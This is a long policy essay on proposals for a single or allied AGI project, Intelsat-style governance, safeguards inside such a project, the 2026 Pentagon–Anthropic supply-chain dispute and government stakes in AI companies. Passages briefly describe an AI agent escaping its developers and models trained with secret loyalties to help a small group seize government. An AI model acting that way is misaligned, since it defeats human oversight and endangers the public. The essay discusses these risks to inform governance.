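### The Manhattan Project comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start some form of national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he doubted that start-ups could protect such powerful models from foreign spies. He did not necessarily expect nationalisation, and thought AI companies might work with the Pentagon much as Lockheed Martin does.

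That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The detailed recommendations were less dramatic, consisting of long government contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

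The original Manhattan Project had unusual power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how officials hid the account that funded it from Congress, the Cabinet and even the Vice President. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, could claim scarce materials ahead of almost everyone else. The project tested a bomb within about three years.

No company was selling atomic bombs when the Manhattan Project began in 1942, whereas a government that wanted a single AI project today would have to absorb or close several businesses with millions of customers. Groves, the project's director, could tell that it had succeeded when the bomb exploded, but an AI project would have to decide repeatedly whether its latest model was good enough and safe enough to use.

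The Manhattan Project is also a warning to allies. Britain contributed research and scientists, and under a secret 1943 agreement the United States needed British consent to use the bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of this cooperation, and few of the members of Congress who voted for it knew of the agreement. An ally that joins an American AI project would therefore be wise to secure its rights in a ratified treaty, or to keep control of something the project needs.

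### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wants a project that includes allies and companies from the start. It is one of four institutions in his plan:

- **Domestic regulation.** Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run and assess its risks. Later they might need approval to begin.
- **An International AI Agency.** Modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, it would check that national rules met a common standard.
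- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips.
- **A US-led allied partnership.** This would carry out frontier training.

The partnership would consist of the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Companies would design the chips, run the data centres and develop the models, and could profit from the results. Governments would contribute money, land, permits, energy and security.

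Belfield would put the main cluster of chips in one place in the United States, under the protection of American security agencies. Spreading it over several countries would slow training, give spies more places to attack, and make it harder to convince rivals such as China that nobody was running a separate secret project.

The partnership would grow in steps:

1. Members order the next generation of chips in advance, since companies will already have bought the current one.
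2. The partnership builds a cluster and trains a pilot model, with thorough testing before, during and after the run.
3. If the pilot goes well, members pay for a bigger cluster with each new generation of chips, roughly every one or two years.
4. Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. Private developers can join it, build on its models or train smaller ones.
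5. The partnership shares some information about its training runs with rival countries, to reassure them that it is not preparing a surprise attack.

Belfield's main comparison is with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors. Countries that paid more got more technology and earlier deliveries. He admits that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

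He compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one by ranking them from 1 (best) to 3:

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first in five of the seven rows, but this count is only a rough guide to which option is best, because the ranks are Belfield's judgements and do not show how large the gaps are. Some rows also overlap, since a project that avoids races will usually be more peaceful. The allied project ranks last on feasibility, which may matter more than all the other rows because its benefits depend on it being started.

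The first row is debatable too. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and to consult allies and companies, which would be free to leave. That would give allied governments some influence, but their citizens might not regard consultation as democratic consent. The plan gives unions, charities and ordinary citizens no formal role, though Belfield expects extensive public debate.

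His argument about cost has weakened since 2024. He expected a training run in 2030 to use up to 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's, on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought only a few companies could attempt such a run, and that failure might bankrupt them. But the largest technology companies together now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so they may not need government money.

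### Comsat, a private company with a public purpose

The best precedent for a shared commercial project is the first global satellite network. Around 1960 AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, planned its own satellite system. Officials worried that this system would be a monopoly serving mainly rich countries. They wanted one that also reached poorer countries, partly to win them over in the Cold War, and they wanted a quick success in space.

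The US *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorised a new company, Comsat, to build a communications satellite system with other countries. Comsat was a private, for-profit company that sold shares, but the President appointed three of its 15 directors with the Senate's approval. Telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares elected six directors, and the other shareholders elected the remaining six. No single telephone company could vote for more than three candidates, which limited AT&T's influence.

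The government had only three of Comsat's 15 directors and could not control the company, so it relied mostly on regulation. The Federal Communications Commission supervised Comsat's prices, made it buy equipment competitively and approved its later share issues and loans. The President supervised its dealings with foreign governments. The six directors for "the public" represented investors, and telephone users who owned no shares had no vote.

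### How Intelsat divided the votes

In August 1964 the United States and its partners founded Intelsat, an international body to own the satellites. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the equipment. The founders were mostly rich American allies, though Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) also lists the Vatican.

Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member's votes matched its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. Negotiators based the first quotas on estimates of telephone traffic. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) puts the American share at 60.1%, but it also reports a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, which implies a starting share of about 61%.

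With 61 votes out of 100, the United States could win any ordinary decision alone. New members' quotas came out of the founders' quotas but could total at most 17%. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61, or about 50.6, which was still a majority.

Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States was the largest member and started with 61 votes, so these decisions initially needed 73.5. The other members had 39 votes between them and could not approve such decisions without the United States, which itself needed the support of members with at least 12.5 votes.

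If members could not agree within 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 votes beyond those of the United States. Canada, Japan and Australia together had that many, so the United States could wait two months and then outvote all of Europe with their help.

A small member had much less influence. Take an imaginary country with a quota of 1%:

| | United States | Country with 1% |
|---|---|---|
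| Votes at the start | 61 | 1 |
| Votes after the maximum number of newcomers | About 50.6 | 0.83 |
| Share of the first $200 million | $122 million | $2 million |
| Seat on the governing committee | Its own | Only jointly, with members that bring the total to 1.5% |
| Ordinary decisions | Can win alone | Cannot change the result if the United States votes |
| Important decisions | Needs 12.5 more votes | Supplies 1 of the 12.5 |

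The small country got satellite service, a return on its money and free access to the system's inventions, and might reasonably have accepted these instead of power. Members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because everyone could predict the result of a vote.

### Why members privatised it

The first agreement was temporary, which helped the United States get a deal quickly. Its partners accepted American control because they expected a better bargain later, when their own technology had caught up. They got one in 1973, when a new agreement capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from Comsat, with a transition until 1979. The new agreement also made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems.

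By then, Intelsat had achieved its main aim. It covered every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, though the 1964 agreement had set a target of 1967. The Soviet Union's rival system stayed small.

Competition later undermined Intelsat. Countries launched domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat had to cut its prices in rich countries to keep customers. Its rules did not let it charge poor countries more, so they paid the lower prices too. Rich members were less willing to support this arrangement once the Cold War ended. The rules on Comsat's mixed board lapsed in March 2000, according to the US Code, and members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

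MacAskill and Hadshar see Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. That seems right, and Intelsat also shows that allies will join on quite unequal terms. It is weaker evidence that a joint project can remain without rivals. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for little more than a decade, while the founders of an AI project would probably want to prevent rivals for as long as the technology was dangerous.

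### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on the precedent. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan could join later. Leaving it out of the founding group might make it easier for China to take part, but is risky because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

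The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop its models. Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them. Non-member countries could also get some of the profits, access to models and promises about their sovereignty if they obeyed the same limit. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that obeyed the rules would receive 10%, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

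If all the shares carried votes, the United States would need 14.7 more votes for a major decision, almost all the votes the other founders held. But companies' shares would not carry votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the other shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds mark by itself. The only real check would be the founders' separate vote, which the draft treaty leaves out. A final version would have to fix this, or allies could sign a treaty without the protection they thought they had.

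Forethought also proposes physical checks. Half the computing would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and divide the pieces among the founders, so that nobody could open a model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project, but a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and someone who controls the building may then be able to copy it. The shutdown switches would also allow a hostile state to halt the project if it could get hold of one founder's access.

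The United States would probably need a strong reason to accept any of this. It already had most of the technology for satellites, but it depends on allies for AI chips and the machines that make them, so MacAskill and Hadshar expect those allies to bargain harder. AI is also more useful to armies than satellite telephones were, which makes it harder to share. Forethought describes most of the research in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) as work in progress that it does not plan to continue, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

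### Closing private projects without nationalising them

A government could end frontier development at OpenAI and Anthropic without buying the companies, by denying them the resources they need to train models.

Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which officials used to speed up vaccine supplies in 2020. The Act lets the President control the distribution of essential materials and services, and require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. If officials used it to reserve nearly all advanced chips and data centres for a government project, private developers could keep their staff and shareholders but could not train larger models.

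Belfield's proposal would achieve much the same result by having chipmakers favour the partnership. Either method would work slowly if it covered only new chips. A company that already had a million chips could go on training with them for years, so a government that wanted quick results would need to control existing chips as well.

That would be legally doubtful. Before using the Act to control general distribution in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that no less disruptive measure would meet the need. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that such broad use is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Companies would surely sue. Belfield thinks they are more likely to help willingly in a partnership that lets them profit than under an order.

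### Safeguards inside the project

Once a government had closed the alternatives, the project's own controls would matter much more. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is a good idea, and asks how to make it less dangerous if it happens. She proposes seven safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical staff must tell leaders about dangerous abilities, and can object without losing their jobs |
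| Pauses | Both staff and leaders can stop work in an emergency, and each new stage needs a case that it is safe |
| A board | Technical experts have legal power to reject a new training run or wider permissions for a model |
| Audit | One team checks how the project manages risk, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| A geopolitics team | It follows rivals' progress and plans for theft, military threats and attempts to seize power from inside |
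| Verification | Engineers develop ways to check that countries obey a future agreement to limit AI |
| Limits on automated research | The board decides how far AI systems may help to build their successors |

Reports would be due at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and after each set increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. A smaller set increase would mean more frequent reports. In the company policies Hastings-Woodhouse cites, OpenAI's trigger was a doubling, Anthropic's a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold increase. Over a tenfold increase, OpenAI's rule would produce three reports and the other two rules one each.

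For emergencies, she suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Under these rules, the alert that preceded the Hugging Face breach would have gone to the project's leaders, auditors and risk team, and staff could have called a pause themselves. But quick reporting does not help if the leaders want to carry on. The board's veto is therefore the most important safeguard, and Congress would have to put it into law. Even then, a President who wanted to win a race could heavily pressure the board or appoint members who agreed with him.

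Hastings-Woodhouse also wants leaders to stay willing to give up on reaching AGI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely. This would be hard for a project that existed to beat China, because its director would have to tell Congress that the country should stop after spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Would one project end the race?

Merging the American projects would remove most of the commercial pressure to release a model before a competitor does. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this but suggests the gain may be small. Teams inside a merged project could still race one another, and good regulation could also slow separate companies. Competition can also encourage safety, since companies look for faults in one another's models and some customers will pay for a more reliable product.

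A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling all the chips could speed up American progress, and a longer lead would leave more time to pause at a dangerous stage. But the merger itself would take time, and China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to slow the American one.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China in AI. Pooling chips in a single project adds six months to that lead, bureaucracy subtracts four, and an alarmed China speeds up by five, so the lead shrinks to six months. If China cannot speed up because it lacks chips, the lead grows to 11 months. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer probably depends on how well export controls work.

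Belfield expects an allied project to frighten China less than a purely American one, because it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack in secret. That is plausible for military plans but less convincing for the wider balance of power, since China would still face a coalition trying to keep it from getting the best chips.

### One target or several

Security is probably the strongest argument for a single project. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it would need the fourth or fifth to stop a determined state. Governments know more about this kind of security than companies do, and one project would leave fewer systems to defend.

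A single project would also be a far more valuable target. A spy who infiltrated it could steal the best work of the whole industry, rather than one company's model that several rivals could roughly match. The project might also have as many buildings and employees to protect as the separate companies did. Forethought thinks the project's models would be harder to steal but that China would try much harder to steal them, and it does not know which effect is larger.

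The Manhattan Project was extremely secret, yet several people passed its work to the Soviet Union. The most damaging was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team. His case is an argument against including allies, though Americans spied for the Soviet Union as well. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multinational project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone could rule the idea out.

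The project would also lose some of its staff because of tighter security. Employees might have to work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside, ask permission to travel and answer questions about their private lives. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens who might not get security clearance.

Forethought's alternative is for the government to provide several companies with strong security, or require them to have it. This would avoid creating a single, especially valuable target, but the government would have to find enough experts for all the companies. It would also need to protect outsiders from the models, since stronger defences against spies do not stop an AI agent from escaping.

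### Who would catch the mistakes?

Each extra developer adds to the chance that something goes badly wrong. If four companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of them does is 18.5%. A single project with the same 5% risk would be much safer.

But merging the companies could raise the risk at the one that remains. If that risk rose above 18.5%, the country would have been better off with four companies. A single project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to find its faults, and it could classify embarrassing results. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, but a secret project might have hidden its role for years.

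Assuming independence exaggerates the benefit of merging. AI companies use similar methods, so one hidden flaw could affect all of them, and the true chance for four companies would then be below 18.5%. But separate companies try different safety techniques, and a single project might choose the wrong one for everybody. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, which would keep some variety as long as the leaders kept funding unfashionable research.

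### Concentrated power

Forethought mainly objects that a single project would have too much power. It would have more computing power and talent than any company has now, and it would have no Western rival. It would have less reason to sell its best models widely, so people outside it would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the President than several companies could be.

In the worst case, a small group could use the models to take over the government. Forethought worries about secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. Outsiders with their own advanced models might detect this, but a single project would leave fewer such outsiders.

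Rules could reduce the danger by requiring the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, to publish its risk assessments, and to stay out of lobbying and the media. But a government can repeal such rules, or stop enforcing them once it has the models. By contrast, a company that abuses its customers today can lose them to a competitor.

This objection is persuasive, but private development is also concentrating power. Belfield counts only four or five companies, and their partners, that could work at the frontier in 2024. If costs keep rising, the choice may be between one public project and two or three private ones, and voters cannot remove the head of a private company. An allied project could be better than either if the allies had real vetoes, though it would be little better than a national one if they were only consulted.

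### Is a single project inevitable?

Forethought disagrees with some supporters' argument that the project will happen anyway, so it is better to plan a good one early. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If a frontier model costs $100 billion to train and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the market and each make a $25 billion profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and a government can get much of the control it wants through contracts.

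Forethought concluded in 2024 that nobody should be confident either way, but that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. Its 2026 note tentatively favours an international project. Part of the difference is that the later proposal gives allies votes and physical controls that a purely American project would lack. The two still differ on how far to trust such checks. The earlier analysis found no plan that was nearly strong enough, and the gaps in the draft treaty suggest that this is still true.

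Forethought also describes two arrangements that stop short of a full merger. In one, a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies that could adapt and sell them. In the other, the companies would stay separate but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A government could introduce this requirement, in effect a licence for training runs, without first deciding whether to merge the companies.

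## The state as customer and shareholder: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the proposals for public stakes

A government can gain power over AI companies by becoming an important customer or owning shares, without passing a licensing law or merging the companies into one project. In 2026 the US government used its position as a customer against Anthropic. Senior officials also reportedly held early talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about acquiring shares or splitting profits, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

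### The clause Anthropic refused

Most of the reliable detail about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special government version since March 2025.

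Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after handing it over. The Pentagon accepted the limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company a development contract in 2025.

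In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and demanded a new clause letting it and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can legally buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and an AI system could combine them into a file on every citizen. The Pentagon's clause would have done little to prevent this because it allowed any lawful use.

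In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic was therefore resisting a general policy, and an exception for one supplier would have encouraged others to ask for one.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either name it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

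At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that made army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

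The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording, saying "I think we are very close here".

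By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Nobody could test these estimates because a court suspended the measures within a month.

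### Could the Defense Production Act have forced Anthropic to comply?

Hegseth did not carry out his second threat, which relied on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to make companies accept its orders and fill them first. Officials used that power to speed up vaccine supplies in 2020. The Act also lets the government expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies, and demand information from companies. In 2023, President Biden used the Act's information power to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

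The Act covers services and technical information as well as physical goods, so it may cover software. It is less clear whether officials can use it to order a product that the company does not sell. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were regular terms. The Pentagon could have replied that it was ordering the same Claude it already had, with the prohibitions removed from the contract.

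The Pentagon's position would have been weaker if Claude itself had refused a task. Anthropic would then have had to retrain the model, which looks much more like making a new product. Anthropic could also have claimed that the government was violating its right to free speech by forcing it to change what its model says. The dispute settled neither question.

Judge Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since a company could hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. They are not quite contradictory, because the more a military depends on a supplier, the more an unreliable supplier can hurt it. But it would be very strange to force a company to supply software if you really believed it might sabotage that software.

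### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different supply-chain laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. It filed both cases on 9 March and got opposite results:

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 measure on military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate how a product works |
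| First ruling | Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March | The appeals court refused to suspend them on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | No unlawful retaliation |
| Fair procedure | The government should have heard Anthropic first | No violation of Anthropic's rights |

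Judge Lin found nothing to support the fear of sabotage. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before installing it, and the government eventually stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington held that this counts as manipulating how the product works, whatever the motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the company had "noble intentions". On the speech claim, the majority held that the "supply chain risk" designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, as summarized in the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation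 Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She has a point, because every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reading a defence secretary could probably find grounds to exclude almost any of them.

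The rulings overlap less than the headlines suggested. The majority in Washington said that it had "no quarrel" with the California decision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Together they leave Anthropic roughly here:

| Use of Claude | Under the February posts | After both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's own systems | Banned after a phase-out | Banned |
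| A contractor's work for the Pentagon | Banned | Banned |
| The same contractor's other business | Banned | Allowed |
| Other federal agencies | Banned after a phase-out | Allowed |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings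 that favoured the executive.

### A customer's choice or a punishment?

The government's case starts with democratic authority. Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

Another, practical argument is that an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company's permission. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for exceptions to the two prohibitions. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. In April the appeals court cited similar concerns when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively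 contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a handover. But the reasons do not explain why the Treasury or the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for civilian work.

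Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. She pointed to the timing and language of the posts, and to the Pentagon's failure to discuss any milder option. She also noted that officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the model whose hacking ability alarmed them in April. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, sees the case as a warning about officials who make flimsy security claims and attack companies on social media.

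The evidence of punishment is strong for the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond any military need. It is weaker for the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, because the department might well have dropped a supplier that refused its standard clause, even one that had kept quiet.

A government that is a big customer can change how an AI company behaves without passing a rule. A law requiring every AI developer to permit lethal autonomous weapons would need a majority in Congress, but Hegseth needed only a memo to make this a condition of Pentagon contracts. Other developers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses.

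### Intel, OpenAI and Sarvam

Shares would tie the government to a company for longer than a contract does. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It used grants that it had awarded but not yet paid out, so the public got shares for money it had expected to give away. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

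According to Kalash, OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company so that citizens could share in the gains from AI. It has also proposed a public wealth fund, which would give people a stake in AI-driven growth even if they own no investments.

India's government could reportedly take a small share of Sarvam AI in return for support from its IndiaAI Mission, which offers domestic developers public money and computing power. This is close to what an ordinary investor does. OpenAI's 5% would be more like a gift, though the company might expect something in return. Kalash suggests that a small public stake could serve as political insurance and might cost a company less than strict regulation or a break-up.

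### What 5% would be worth

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and has 950 million shares. It creates 50 million new shares and gives them to the government, which then owns 5% of the company. If the company's value stays the same, the stake is worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

People could not spend that money unless the company paid dividends or the government sold shares. If the government paid out 4% of the stake's value each year, each person would get about $6. If the company's value fell by 60%, the stake would be worth $20 billion and the payment would drop to a little over $2.

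The stake's voting power depends on the kind of shares:

| Government's shares | Value | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares, one vote each | $50 billion | 5% |
| Ordinary shares, but a founder owns 10% of the company with ten votes a share | $50 billion | 2.6% |
| Non-voting shares | About $50 billion | None |

A government with 5% of the votes would usually not change the outcome, but it could decide a close contest, such as a merger on which the other shareholders split 48% to 47%. Special rights, such as those attached to China's golden shares, can also make a 1% stake more powerful than an ordinary 10% one.

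Senator Sanders's proposed 50% stake would be worth $500 billion in this example. If the stake consisted of ordinary voting shares, the government could block any decision that needed a majority.

### Kalash's passive fund

Kalash accepts public stakes but wants to prevent officials from using them to run the company. His design has these main parts:

1. **A separate fund.** A public wealth fund holds the shares. The ministries that regulate AI, buy it or use it do not.
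2. **Few or no votes.** The law caps or suspends the fund's voting rights. The fund either takes no board seats or fills them with independent people who have a narrow financial job.
3. **No special treatment.** The company still has to compete for government contracts and remains subject to the same competition, liability and safety laws as everyone else.
4. **No automatic rescue.** If the company fails, the government does not have to save it.

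The fund could spend its returns on retraining workers, on computing power for universities and start-ups, or on payments to citizens like those Alaska makes from its oil fund. When a company receives public support, Kalash also proposes that the government negotiate protections in case the company does badly, including warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) and a promise to keep important public services running. Independent parties could hold copies of the company's safety documents in case it goes bankrupt.

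Alaska's experience is mixed, and it shows that politicians can cut whatever part of a fund the law leaves unprotected. The state constitution protects the main body of Alaska's fund, which has grown for decades, but not the yearly payments. In 2016 the governor cut those payments by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

A passive stake also does nothing for safety by itself. A fund without votes could not have made OpenAI stop the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. The escrowed documents might help investigators afterwards, but the government could require companies by law to escrow them without owning a stake.

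### For and against public ownership

Baig and Annett, the economists who compared AI with nuclear power, want the state to own more than a passive stake. They give two reasons besides safety, according to The Business Times. The first is that a few companies are building systems that whole economies may depend on, and those companies can turn their wealth into political influence. The second is that the public deserves a share of the profits, because decades of publicly funded research made modern AI possible and companies trained their models on text and images that millions of people produced.

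The fairness argument is appealing, but it supports a tax on AI profits about as well as it supports public ownership. It also applies to people outside the United States. People in India and Brazil wrote some of the training data too, and a wealth fund for Americans would pay them nothing.

The argument about power can be used for or against public ownership, which would weaken a few rich executives but strengthen the officials who control the shares. Those officials might be like the ones who tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its market in a single afternoon.

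Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies outright, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He sees a market as a way of discovering which ideas work. Companies try different products, most fail, and money moves to the ones people want. If the government were a co-owner, he argues, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and the industry would stagnate. R Street also warns of harm to free speech, and prefers broad taxes or general rules.

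His objection is persuasive against a 50% voting stake, which would make politicians responsible for a company's decisions, but much less so against the kind of fund Kalash describes. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and those companies still compete with one another. But Norway's fund invests only abroad, so the government rarely regulates the companies it holds shares in. An American fund that held shares in OpenAI would not have this advantage.

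### Shareholder, customer and regulator

A government has different interests in each role. As a shareholder, it wants the company to be worth more. As a customer, it wants capable models at a low price, with few restrictions on their use. As a regulator, it may have to delay the company's most profitable model or stop the Pentagon from using it. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated reactors, a milder conflict since the commission did not profit from them.

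The United States has already mixed some of these roles. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China in return for export licences. Export controls are supposed to keep dangerous technology away from rivals, but under this arrangement the government earned more when it allowed more sales.

A stake in one company would also affect how the government treated its competitors. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. If the government had already owned 5% of OpenAI, and customers leaving Anthropic had raised OpenAI's value by $20 billion, the government would have gained $1 billion on paper from blacklisting Anthropic. Even if officials had acted honestly, Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt their motives.

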